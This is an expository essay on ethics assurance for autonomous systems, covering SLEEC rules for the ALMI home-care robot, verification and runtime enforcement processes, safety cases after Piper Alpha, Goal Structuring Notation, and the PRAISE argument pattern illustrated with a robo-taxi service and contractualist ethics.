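# Ethics Assurance for Autonomous Systems, from Requirements to Operation and Change

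## What ethics assurance covers over a system's life

Ethics assurance means giving people justified confidence that using a particular autonomous system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. Such systems, which include home-help robots, driverless taxis and firefighting drones, act with some independence among people. The idea comes from safety engineering. In defence, aviation and healthcare, regulators often want a structured argument that a system will be acceptably safe before they let anyone operate it. Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted such arguments after the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes assurance in general as providing justified confidence in some property of interest. Engineers usually choose safety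 as that property, but a growing group of researchers now chooses ethical acceptability.

Porter and colleagues define that property using the idea of a social contract. They consider the use of a system ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably object to its use in the intended context. They say this standard is more demanding than much proposed regulation. The claim also applies only to a particular place and way of using the system. A care robot that nobody could reasonably object to in a staffed clinic might be objectionable in the flat of someone who lives alone.

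Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, observes that freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely if ever certain, and that engineers can only communicate it with a degree of confidence, which depends on the protective measures in place, the uncertainties they acknowledge and the assumptions they make. This presumably applies even more to ethics, since people disagree about which objections are reasonable.

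### Principles, audits and safety

Published ethical principles supply some of the raw material for ethics assurance, but publishing them is not itself assurance. Between 2014 and 2019, public and private bodies published well over 80 major sets of principles for AI and autonomous systems, and the reviews that Porter and colleagues cite found wide agreement among them on values such as transparency, justice and privacy. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, point out that principles this general, such as respect for privacy, well-being or autonomy, give little idea of how to apply them. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI names respect for human dignity as a value. Turning that into requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed takes substantial work, and someone would have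 to do it again for a self-driving car. The requirements need to describe behaviour that an engineer can test, such as whether the robot asks before it calls for help, because "dignity" alone is too general to test against.

The line between assurance and auditing is less sharp. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take the distinction from business accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements and records for accuracy, while an assurance also examines the processes that produced them. In their account of AI, audits look at a system's outcomes, mostly take place after deployment, and have a punitive side because auditors look for failures to comply. Assurance looks at process as well as outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and is meant to help developers fix problems. They treat audits as a major part of assurance.

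Some of this is a matter of definition, as Kim and colleagues more or less acknowledge, since other researchers use "audit" for end-to-end reviews of just this kind. The choice of word matters little, but the timing of the review is important. An audit that finds after a year that a care robot has been ignoring its user's refusals comes too late for that user. A clean record of outcomes also would not show whether anyone had ever asked users what they might object to. Kim and colleagues take it as a widely accepted premise that a good process causes good outcomes, and do not try to establish it. They examine both process and outcomes because each gives an incomplete signal.

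Safety assurance is the field closest to ethics assurance. Habli defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. Harm here primarily means physical injury, but more recently it also includes psychological and environmental damage. A robot could be very safe by this definition and still be ethically unacceptable. For example, a robot that blocks the door to keep a confused user indoors may well prevent accidents, but it restricts the user's freedom without their agreement. Habli warns against safety measures that unjustly limit personal freedom, and argues that considering safety in isolation from fairness is hard and counterproductive, because risk is always acceptable or unacceptable *to someone*. Safety therefore becomes one part of a wider ethical argument, alongside benefit, autonomy and the fair distribution of all three.

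Safety engineers have also begun to include ethical concerns in their arguments. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case that addresses privacy and equity alongside safety. An ethics assurance argument of the kind Porter and colleagues propose still differs, because it has to show that the system benefits the people it affects. A robot that stays switched off is safe, but it would not meet this requirement.

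### The ALMI robot and the form of its rules

Engineers need precise requirements to check a robot's ethical behaviour. The home-care robot of the ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) illustrates such requirements. The prototype is PAL Robotics' TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm, to which the project added AI components for perception, speech recognition, reasoning and planning. It is intended for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments who lives at home. The project team chose two tasks with potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona. The robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by bringing the ingredients and giving reminders of the steps, and it calls emergency support if the user is lying on the floor or a fire breaks out.

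Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for this robot. They are SLEEC rules, so named because each states a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirement. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced rules of this kind in 2022. As Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, note, the people who define such requirements are typically not engineers but ethicists, lawyers and social scientists, which goes some way to explain why the rules read almost like English:

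- R1, the meal reminder: `when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes`, with the exception `unless userOccupied then RemindLater`.
- R2, the smoke alarm: `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`. It has no exception.
- R3, the person on the floor: `when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`, with the exception `unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`.

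In plain words, R3 requires the robot to call for help within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. If the person does not agree to the call, the robot must refrain from calling for four minutes. (A later passage of the same paper puts the ban at three minutes; the rule itself has four.)

R3 contains nearly everything that a SLEEC rule can contain. A rule can refer only to *capabilities*, the things the robot can sense or do. For R3, the robot must be able to detect a person on the floor, make an emergency call and find out whether the person assents. Calling for help doesn't itself require checking for assent, but Calinescu and colleagues include the check because ethical frameworks for AI suggested it. Assent is a *proxy*, a concrete stand-in, for the abstract principle of autonomy. Ethical requirements can therefore change what engineers have to build as well as how the finished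 machine behaves.

Some capabilities appear in rules as *events*, which happen at an instant and have capitalized names, such as `HumanOnFloor` and `CallEmergencySupport`. Others appear as *measures*, which are values the robot reads when it needs them. Their names start in lower case, as in `humanAssents`, which is either true or false. The event that starts a rule is its *trigger*. A trigger may carry an extra condition on measures, though R3's does not. The event that the rule then requires is the *response*, and "within 4 minutes" is its *deadline*. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the same conventions in a rule that gives a system two minutes to explain an adaptation it has carried out. A rule can also specify what happens if the deadline passes. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in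 Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), a rehabilitation robot must gently wake a patient for a meal within five minutes or else alert a nurse.

The "unless" part is the *defeater*, which De Sanctis and colleagues call a hedge clause. A defeater can replace the default response with another one, as in R1, where the robot postpones the reminder if the user is busy. It can also replace it with a temporary ban, as in R3. A defeater with no response of its own cancels the rule.

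Matters get trickier when a rule has several defeaters. Its general form is then:

when C₀ then O₀, unless C₁ then O₁, unless C₂ then O₂

where each C is a condition and each O a required response. De Sanctis and colleagues read this as a chain. Response Oᵢ binds when C₀ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ all hold and Cᵢ₊₁ does not, so a later defeater counts only if every earlier one holds as well. Calinescu and colleagues, on the other hand, word their definition so that any true defeater displaces the default response and the outermost one decides what follows.

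These readings can require different actions under the same rule. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when a remote operator starts its camera, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees, in which case the rule requires nothing. If nobody is nearby and it is 40 degrees, the heat is irrelevant on the chain reading, and the drone must sound its alarm. On the wording of Calinescu and colleagues, the heat cancels the rule and the drone need not do anything. The ALMI rules have at most one defeater each, so this difference does not affect them, but anyone who moves a longer rule from one tool to another should check which reading applies.

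### Verification and validation

Once the rules exist, *verification* shows that a design or system obeys its stated requirements, and *validation* shows that those requirements are the right ones. The US standards body NIST uses the definition of verification in the international standard ISO 9000:2015, which is confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system fulfils specified requirements. NIST's entry for *validation* has a parallel definition that concerns the requirements for a specific intended use, and another that refers to stakeholders' true needs and expectations. IEEE's *System Validation* notes that a system can pass every verification check and still fail validation because its requirements were wrong, incomplete or misunderstood.

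For R3, engineers might prove that the robot always calls within four minutes when the user assents, and never calls during the ban when the user does not. This would fully verify the rule, but it would leave open whether four minutes is soon enough after a bad fall, whether a "no" from someone with a cognitive impairment, perhaps in shock, should count as a refusal, and what the robot should do once the ban ends. More verification can't answer these questions, because it only checks whether the robot follows the rule. People have to judge the rule itself, and they may not agree. Calinescu and colleagues accept that stakeholders can interpret the same value so differently that no consensus on requirements is possible.

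*The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) uses the term "well-formedness validation" for checking a rule set for conflicts, redundancies and similar problems. The term can mislead because, although the right requirements ought to pass these checks, a consistent set of bad rules might pass them too. It is clearer to call this work well-formedness checking and to keep "validation" for the wider judgement of whether the rules are the right ones.

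### Two processes from first principles to a working robot

Two research groups have described the whole process of getting from principles to a robot that acts on rules. They agree on much of it, including the SLEEC rules and Townsend's method for eliciting them. They differ most over what happens once the robot is in use.

De Sanctis and colleagues call theirs SLEEC@run.time and describe it explicitly as an ethics assurance process. It has four phases:

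1. Elicitation. Developers start from ethical principles and the robot's capabilities, draft rules, and revise them with experts and stakeholders until no new concerns come up.
2. Formal specification and analysis. They translate the rules into an Abstract State Machine, a mathematical model of computation that software can both analyse and execute.
3. Development of the enforcement layer. Engineers build a separate piece of software and connect it to the robot.
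4. Operation. The enforcement layer monitors conditions around the robot, runs the rule model when conditions change, and instructs the robot whenever a rule applies.

The group's shorter paper places the first three phases at design time and the fourth at run time. An evolution loop surrounds all four. Symptoms or signals from any phase can prompt stakeholders to reassess the rules, and the refined rules go through formal analysis again before someone uploads them to the running enforcement layer. Because the rules are in that layer and not in the robot's own program, stakeholders can change them without changing the program.

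Calinescu and colleagues describe a process with five stages. The first specifies the robot's capabilities, with use cases that explain them to people without technical training. The rules the robot must follow are elicited in the second stage and checked for well-formedness in the third. In the fourth stage, implementation, developers label training data so that the robot learns to distinguish compliant from non-compliant situations, and they add guardrails that constrain its actions at run time. In the fifth stage, verification, a tool checks a formal model of the robot's design against the rules and returns a counterexample if the design can break one. Developers may go back from any stage to an earlier one. If they still cannot complete a stage, the project stops.

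Calinescu and colleagues count cancelling the project during the five-stage process as a valid, even positive, outcome. A team may cancel because stakeholders fail to agree on the requirements, because the rules require a capability that is technically impossible or too expensive, or because the team has removed so many ethically troublesome capabilities that the robot is no longer useful. For example, if no affordable robot could tell whether a fallen person had assented to a call, the team could not implement R3 as written and would have to find another rule, drop the task or give up the project.

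SLEEC@run.time has no comparable point at which developers decide whether the robot should exist. Its elicitation phase ends when the rules are stable, by which point developers are expected to have resolved all the conflicts they identified. De Sanctis and colleagues describe situations in which a system behaves unacceptably and cannot return to acceptable behaviour, and they list incomplete rules among the causes, but they do not link these situations to any such decision. Their process also has no separate stage for capabilities. It maps principles onto capabilities, whereas in the five-stage process the capabilities can also be revised.

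The two approaches also differ in their evidence that the robot will obey the rules. The fifth stage of Calinescu and colleagues' process produces a proof that the robot's design complies. SLEEC@run.time analyses the rules formally but does not prove that the design complies with them; it relies on its enforcement layer to correct the robot during operation. A proof covers every behaviour of the model, but it applies to the robot only as far as the model matches it. Enforcement acts on the robot itself, but the evidence for it comes from tests, and it depends on the robot carrying out the instructions it receives. De Sanctis and colleagues recognise that dependence by including unfulfilled instructions among the ways a system can end up beyond correction. There is no obvious reason why a developer should not use both proof and enforcement.

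The five-stage process formally ends when the robot is deployed or cancelled. After deployment, developers can still update the guardrails when a user's consent or an emergency protocol changes, without retraining the whole system, because the guardrails are separate from the robot's core logic. But no stage is devoted to detecting when such a change is needed. Calinescu and colleagues list adaptation to changing norms at run time among the open challenges, because the system must adapt without losing the guarantees established in earlier stages. The tutorial by Ribeiro and colleagues, which comes from the same research community at York, likewise covers elicitation, well-formedness and the verification of designs, but has no stage for operation.

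SLEEC@run.time goes further by treating operation as a phase in its own right and providing a way to introduce new rules into a working robot. That way of updating rules is so far more a plan than a demonstrated procedure. De Sanctis and colleagues measured whether the enforcement layer selects the right response, how much delay it adds, and how that delay grows with the number of rules, but none of these measurements involved replacing rules during operation. The process also does not specify which signals should prompt a reassessment or how quickly somebody must act on them.

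Both processes also lack a stage for withdrawing a robot after deployment. Calinescu and colleagues place cancellation before deployment, and the evolution loop of De Sanctis and colleagues assumes that the robot will keep operating under better rules. Suppose that, a year into service, it becomes clear that R3 needs a capability the ALMI robot does not have and cannot acquire. The team could have cancelled the project at the design stage, but the robot is now in somebody's home.

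Obeying R1, R2 and R3 would also not settle whether using the robot is ethically acceptable. SLEEC rules specify how a system responds to particular conditions but, as De Sanctis and colleagues say, do not determine its overall objectives. A robot could follow all three rules for a user who would much rather have had a human visitor. To use evidence about the rules to support a conclusion about the robot's use, someone has to write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has the stated property in the stated context. Porter and colleagues' PRAISE pattern is a template for such arguments, drawn in a diagram notation called Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

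The table below merges the stages of both processes and adds the assurance case.

| Stage | Output | Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability specification | List of what the robot can sense and do, with use cases | Human judgement | Which norms does this robot bring into play, and what must it be able to do to meet them? |
| Elicitation | Set of SLEEC rules | Human judgement | Are these the right requirements? |
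| Well-formedness checking | List of conflicts and gaps, then a corrected rule set | Mathematical proof | Can the robot obey all the rules and still do its job? |
| Design verification | Proof of compliance, or a counterexample | Mathematical proof | Does the design obey the rules? |
| Implementation and enforcement | Guardrails or an enforcement layer | Experiment | Does the actual robot obey the rules in the situations tested? |
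| Operation and evolution | Logs, incident records and revised rules | Case reports and observation in service | Do the rules work in this setting, and do they still fit it? |
| Assurance case | One argument that joins the results | Structured argument | Does all of this justify using this robot here? |

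## The structured argument: how the PRAISE pattern works

A developer uses all this evidence in an assurance case, which engineers call a safety case when its main claim is about safety. Ethics assurance cases take their form from safety cases and have some of the same problems.

### Safety cases and Piper Alpha

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Habli and colleagues trace this to the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site and to regulators' shift from prescribing safety measures to setting goals and letting operators show how they would meet them.

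The Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 men on 6 July 1988 and led to the use of safety cases in the offshore oil industry. According to the energy secretary's summary of Lord Cullen's inquiry (Hansard, 1990), Cullen found that the disaster began with an explosion in the gas compression module, and he blamed failures of communication and weak management control. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted the operator, Occidental, over some of them, but they had paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety as a whole. The principal one of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that every operator should comprehensively assess the safety of each installation and present the assessment to the regulator as a safety case.

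Parliament made it unlawful to operate an installation on the UK continental shelf after 30 November 1995 without an accepted safety case, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies for the evaluation. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and ten of the other twelve gave more credit to Cullen's report. The Executive also found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, but its figures came from a limited number of the companies' own safety cases. Habli and colleagues concede that industries have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

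Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should develop alongside the system, from the start of design until decommissioning. They use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. An ethics case could go wrong in the same way, for example if a company wrote it the week before launch.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers at the University of York created Goal Structuring Notation in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument. The notation lays out an argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and references to evidence at the bottom. The table gives its main elements, with an invented example based on R3, the ALMI robot's rule about a person on the floor.

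| Element | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The robot gets help for a user who has fallen and agrees to a call |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals below it | Argue separately about detecting the fall, asking for assent and making the call |
| Context | Information needed to interpret a goal or strategy | The user lives alone in a one-bedroom flat |
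| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The telephone network is working |
| Justification | A reason for choosing this claim or strategy | These are the steps the robot takes before help can come |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Report on the fall-detection tests |
| Module | A self-contained part of a larger argument | Everything about the user's autonomy |
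| Away goal | A claim that another module supports | The robot respects a refusal |

Arrows with solid heads show what supports a claim, and arrows with hollow heads attach context. The diagram may not contain loops, since a claim must not support itself, even indirectly. An argument pattern such as PRAISE uses the same elements but leaves blanks for the details of a particular system.

An author who places two goals beneath a third is asserting that if both are true, the third is true too. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) points out that drawing the diagram makes this reasoning easier to inspect and dispute but does not establish that it is sound.

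Arguments of this kind are *defeasible*, meaning they give good reasons for a conclusion that later information may overturn. Suppose the fall-detection tests were sound and someone has correctly proved that the robot's design obeys R3. The user then loses some hearing and can no longer make out the robot's question about calling for help. The test report and the proof are still sound, but they no longer support the claim that this user will get help. New facts can't overturn a valid mathematical proof from true premises. An assurance case may contain such proofs, but the argument that connects them to life in the flat is still defeasible.

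### The claim at the top of PRAISE

The main claim in PRAISE is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. Porter and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical robo-taxi service, in which driverless cars take passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations within an area five miles wide. Such a car has an *operational design domain*, the engineering term for the conditions in which it is designed to work, including the area, weather and time of day. Anyone writing a case from the pattern has to specify this context, along with the purpose of the service, how people will use it and what the system consists of.

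The claim concerns use because, in Porter and colleagues' view, a claim about use also covers design. If a company has developed a car unethically, its users' good intentions can't make using it acceptable, and people can also misuse a car that the company developed impeccably.

Porter and colleagues' test is that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy. The word "reasonably" is important because somebody will object to almost any new service, and the test does not require unanimous approval. Someone therefore has to examine the reasons for and against deploying the robo-taxis, because neither a petition against them nor a lack of complaints would settle whether the decision passes the test.

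PRAISE supports this claim with an argument about justice, which rests on arguments about beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing unjustified harm) and respect for human autonomy. Porter and colleagues take these four principles from biomedical ethics and add transparency in a supporting role. A separate module defends the choice of principles. Justice is at the top of the diagram, but someone writing a case would start lower down, with the service's benefits.

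### Benefits, harms and constraints on autonomy

The *beneficence argument* has to show that identified groups benefit from the system's use. For the robo-taxi, Porter and colleagues suggest passengers, other people in the area such as pedestrians and residents, workers who develop and run the cars, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. The case records what kind of benefit each group receives, how likely it is, how much it matters to them and how someone will check that it lasts. Claims about likelihood need empirical evidence, and finding out how much a benefit matters might require consulting the group itself.

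This is a strict requirement. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's remark that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". An operator who promises cleaner air, for instance, would need evidence about the journeys the robo-taxis replace. If most passengers would otherwise have walked, the robo-taxis might make the air worse.

The *non-maleficence argument* has a similar structure, with hazards in place of benefits and severity in place of importance. Its goal is that the system causes no *unjustified* harm, since almost everything people do carries some risk. Even driving carefully to the shops puts others at risk, and most people think that is permissible. The author therefore has to identify the hazards, show how engineers have controlled them and record the risk that remains, called the residual risk.

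Porter and colleagues include many hazards that a traditional safety engineer would leave out, such as anxiety, invasions of privacy and exploitation in the supply chain. They also treat discrimination as a hazard because they find this more practical, though they acknowledge that it is usually thought of as an injustice. For example, if the developer trained the car's software on images that under-represent some of the city's residents, the car might be worse at detecting those residents as pedestrians.

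The *human autonomy argument* covers people close to the system, including passengers, pedestrians, other road users and some of the workers who develop it. Its goal is that the system does not unduly constrain them. Four of its sub-goals concern what Porter and colleagues call rational control:

- The system does not unduly nudge or coerce people.
- It does not deceive or misinform them.
- It responds to features of the world that they would want it to respond to. A passenger alone at night might not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party, however efficient the shared route.
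- They can give informed consent or opt out.

Consent is hard to obtain for a service on public streets. Passengers can decide not to book, but pedestrians can hardly avoid every street the cars use. Porter and colleagues think it acceptable for trustworthy regulators to consent on people's behalf when asking them is not feasible. That may be the best available arrangement, but a pedestrian who would have refused has not consented in any ordinary sense. It would be clearer to record the regulator's approval as a reason the constraint is tolerable.

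The remaining sub-goal concerns physical control. People should be able to stop or avoid a malfunctioning car, which requires controls they can reach and enough time, knowledge and skill to use them. Taking control would sometimes be dangerous, since a passenger who suddenly had to take the wheel might cause a crash and then get the blame for something they barely controlled. Porter and colleagues suggest that the car should stop safely by itself before it hands over to anyone.

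Each of the three arguments produces a matrix that records the benefits, residual risks or constraints on autonomy for each group. The illustrative table below combines the three matrices for passengers, pedestrians and human taxi drivers. Many of the entries follow Porter and colleagues' examples, and the others are invented. A real matrix would also include evidence and estimates of likelihood.

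| Group | Benefits | Residual risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Collision, anxiety, loss of privacy | Little say over the route or fellow passengers |
| Pedestrians | Slightly safer streets | Collision, especially for people the car detects less well; filming by the car's cameras | No practical way to opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None identified | Loss of work and income | Must share the road with cars whose behaviour they cannot influence |

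Porter and colleagues name local taxi drivers among those who bear risk, but not among those who benefit. If the case consisted only of the three arguments so far, this might not matter much, because the service benefits several groups, its engineers may have controlled the hazards well, and nobody is coercing the drivers.

### The justice argument and when it stops deployment

The *justice argument* has to show that benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable constraints on autonomy are distributed equitably across all the people affected. Porter and colleagues call a distribution equitable if it takes existing injustices and differences between groups into account and treats people fairly in light of them. The argument includes the conclusions about benefit, harm and autonomy as away goals. The three matrices are then put side by side, and the distribution is examined in three steps.

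The first step is to remove *problematic role combinations*, an idea Porter and colleagues adapt from Hansson's work on the ethics of risk. No group should bear risk without benefit. A group that bears risk for only a minimal benefit should get compensation, and nobody who bears risk should have their autonomy unduly constrained.

The taxi drivers' row fails this step because its benefit cell is empty. Drivers who live locally would enjoy slightly safer streets, but that benefit is minimal, so the operator or the council would still owe them compensation. Porter and colleagues mention retraining and redeployment as options. If the operator funds a programme that gives drivers a realistic route into other work, the team can revise the matrix and continue. If nobody will pay for one, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deploying the service would not be ethically acceptable, however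 much passengers gain from it.

If pedestrians get only slightly safer streets, the operator or the council has to increase that benefit or offer another, perhaps new crossings. The team would also have to decide whether their having no way to opt out is an undue constraint on pedestrians.

The rule may be too strict. Any successful new business may take customers from its competitors, and few people believe that a new bakery must compensate the old one. Porter and colleagues could reply that a city has more control over who uses its streets than over who sells bread, and that automation may eliminate an occupation, whereas ordinary competition only moves customers between businesses. But they do not develop this defence, and "working assumption" is probably the right description of the rule.

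The result also depends on how the author divides people into groups. If the author counts the taxi drivers as "residents", their row disappears and the service passes. A separate row for blind pedestrians may show a serious risk that was hidden in the row for all pedestrians. A reviewer should therefore check the list of groups before reading the matrix entries.

Next the author checks whether the service would *entrench existing inequalities*. The cars might be convenient for most passengers but inaccessible to some disabled people. Low-income residents might have to go further to find affordable transport once the robo-taxis arrive. Either finding could lead to changes in the cars, the streets or the terms of the service. This check reveals some of the differences hidden within broad groups, but only if the team has looked into who lives in the area and how they travel.

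In the last step, a multidisciplinary team and the affected groups, or representatives those groups trust, look for a *reflective equilibrium*. The philosopher John Rawls, who is most closely associated with the term, used the method to arrive at principles of justice, but here the participants use it to judge one distribution. They go back and forth between their intuitions about particular concerns, ethical principles, and technical, legal or financial facts, proposing adjustments as they go. They reach equilibrium when everyone can endorse the distribution without further changes or unpalatable compromises.

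In the robo-taxi example, some residents might agree on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. Others might ask for privacy guarantees or street changes for vulnerable pedestrians. Some of these conditions apply after launch, so the case still depends on what the council and the operator do then.

Porter and colleagues explicitly rule out deployment only for the problematic role combinations. By the pattern's logic, failure at either of the other two steps would also leave the main claim unsupported. They do not explain what a team should do if the participants never reach equilibrium.

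### Transparency as a supporting principle

All of these arguments depend on people having the right information, and PRAISE covers two kinds of transparency. *Assurance transparency* concerns human decisions, such as why the developers chose a particular set of training data. *Machine transparency* concerns the system itself, including explanations of its output. If the robo-taxis repeatedly failed to give way in certain places, investigators might need both, to examine the training data and to find out why someone had changed it.

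Porter and colleagues judge the information by the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation. It should be true, relevant, understandable and the right amount. For example, if bad weather is degrading a car's sensors, the car could warn a remote operator that it will make an emergency stop unless conditions improve or a human takes over. This warning would be much more useful to the operator than a complete sensor log.

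Porter and colleagues give transparency only a supporting role, valuing it only when, and because, it helps put the other principles into practice. More transparency is not always better. A company could bury an important fact under hundreds of pages, someone could use detailed information about passengers against them, and openness can conflict with security.

This module affects how strong the rest of the case is. A taxi drivers' representative can't judge whether the compensation is adequate without knowing how the operator estimated job losses. Any agreement the representative signs without that information is weak evidence that the drivers have no reasonable objection.

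### Reasonable rejection and the veil of ignorance

The test at the top of PRAISE comes from T. M. Scanlon's version of *contractualism*. As *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) explains, Scanlon holds that an action is permissible if one can justify it to others on principles that no one could reasonably reject. Applying the test means considering each person's standpoint. In Scanlon's theory, small gains to many people do not simply add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint.

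To take an invented example, suppose the robo-taxis save each of 10,000 passengers £200 a year and cost each of 100 taxi drivers £15,000. The gains come to £2 million and the losses to £1.5 million, so someone who considers only the net total would approve the service. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) gives this utilitarian approach as one way to specify the principle of justice. Another is *maximin*, which favours whichever option is best for the worst-off people. If those are the drivers, maximin counts against deploying the service without compensation.

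A driver would also have a strong objection on Scanlon's view. Compensating all the drivers in full would cost £1.5 million, which the passengers could pay and still be £500,000 better off between them. It is hard to see how anyone could justify to the drivers a refusal to compensate them. This seems the best argument for Porter and colleagues' rule about role combinations, at least where the gains are large enough to pay for compensation.

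PRAISE departs from Scanlon in some respects. Scanlon asks whether people could reject a principle, whereas Porter and colleagues ask whether they could reject a decision about one system. They also organise the matrices by group, although complaints belong to individuals. The average taxi driver might do reasonably well from retraining, but a 62-year-old driver with a loan on the cab might not. That driver could have a reasonable objection that no row in the matrices records.

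Scanlon also limits his theory to what people owe one another. Porter and colleagues list environmental damage among the hazards, but under their test it counts only if some affected person could object to it. It is not clear whether the loss of a rare beetle would count if nobody minded.

Rawls offers a different way to keep self-interest out of the decision. Participants imagine themselves behind a *veil of ignorance*, not knowing who they are or what position they hold in society. Someone who might turn out to be a taxi driver has good reason to care about what happens to taxi drivers. Porter and colleagues see the appeal of this but doubt that people in a real meeting could do it. They think it more practical to hold participants to a shared aim of finding a result they could justify to everyone, as Scanlon's theory assumes. They recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable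 groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion to that aim. They admit that both philosophers rely on a theoretical fiction.

These precautions are sensible, but the procedure ends when the people in the room agree, whereas the main claim is about what people could reasonably reject. The drivers' representative might accept a bad offer after concluding that the city will go ahead regardless, and an operator might hold out against a fair one. Agreement is useful evidence that nobody has a reasonable objection, and much better evidence if the weaker parties could have said no without losing what they had already been offered.

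### Why justice takes priority

Porter and colleagues call justice "first among equals". They place it directly below the main claim because they think no one could reasonably reject a system that distributes benefits and burdens equitably. This does not mean that justice outweighs the other principles. A service that injured everyone equally would still fail, because the justice argument includes the claim that the system causes no unjustified harm. Justice adds a check on who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens. A service could do a lot of good and little harm while the same people always received the good and escaped the harm.

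The step from an equitable distribution to ethical acceptability is still open to challenge, because people can have reasonable objections that are not about distribution. Residents might object that the council promised a public vote and then cancelled it, or that a better bus service would have helped more people for the same money. None of the goals that Porter and colleagues describe requires a comparison with alternatives such as the bus service, though participants could raise them during the search for equilibrium. Every sub-goal in a PRAISE case could therefore be true and the main claim still be false, as is possible with any defeasible argument.

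### Objections to arguments from principles

Some critics doubt that ethical principles are very useful. In *The Uselessness of AI Ethics*, which Porter and colleagues discuss, Munn calls such principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

Munn considers ethical principles *meaningless* because they are abstract, often leave contested terms undefined and give no guidance when they conflict. Porter and colleagues reply that they explain their terms and set aside a place in the argument for trade-offs. This answers part of the criticism. "Justice" in PRAISE does require some definite things, such as that the operator compensate the taxi drivers. But the pattern also relies on words like "undue", "tolerable" and "minimal", and whoever writes the argument has to decide what they mean in each case. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* warns that developers who face the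 same conflict may resolve it differently. PRAISE would at least make them record how they resolved it, so that others could disagree.

Munn calls the principles *isolated* because engineers disregard them once they are back at work. Munn would prefer more detailed work, such as investigating the quality of a system's training data. Porter and colleagues answer, correctly, that this work has a place in PRAISE, under non-maleficence. Results about SLEEC rules also have a place in PRAISE. For example, a proof that the ALMI robot's design obeys R3 could serve as evidence in the human autonomy argument, since R3 concerns whether the user agrees to a call. But including detailed work in PRAISE does not ensure that engineers will do it, and only experience can show whether they will.

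Munn uses *toothless* to mean that nothing forces anyone to comply. Porter and colleagues expect principles to increasingly inform regulation and eventually the approval of systems, so that companies will find the principles harder to ignore. This is a prediction about regulators, and the pattern does nothing to bring it about. Offshore operators had to take the safety case seriously because running a platform without an accepted one was illegal. An ethics case that a company writes voluntarily, and can quietly abandon when it goes badly, constrains the company much less.

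An older objection comes from *casuists* in medical ethics, who believe that each hard case is unique and that people should judge it by comparing it with clear cases, as a judge might use precedents. They think relying on a few principles dulls people's sense of what a particular situation demands. Toulmin, one of the best-known casuists, criticised "the tyranny of principles", and his model of argument is the basis of Goal Structuring Notation.

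Porter and colleagues respond that comparisons between cases can complement the four principles, and that applying principles takes judgement anyway. They insist that PRAISE is a starting point for deliberation, not a checklist. The reply is reasonable, since the search for reflective equilibrium makes room for intuitions about particular concerns. A team could ask whether the taxi drivers' situation is more like that of the old bakery or that of workers in a closed coal mine. But people tend to fill in the boxes in a diagram, and a hurried team may well treat PRAISE as a checklist despite this warning.

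Porter and colleagues claim only that principles can help when someone works them into a usable framework, and none of the objections rules that out. They do not think that principles guarantee ethical systems, or even that these particular principles are necessary.

### What PRAISE leaves open

The largest practical gap in PRAISE is measurement. An author must determine how much a benefit matters to a group, but Porter and colleagues describe how to do this as an open question. Financial benefits are comparatively easy to measure, but no agreed method exists for comparing a passenger's convenience with a pedestrian's unease about being filmed. Information about life before the system arrived may also be scarce, which makes it hard to say what the system has changed.

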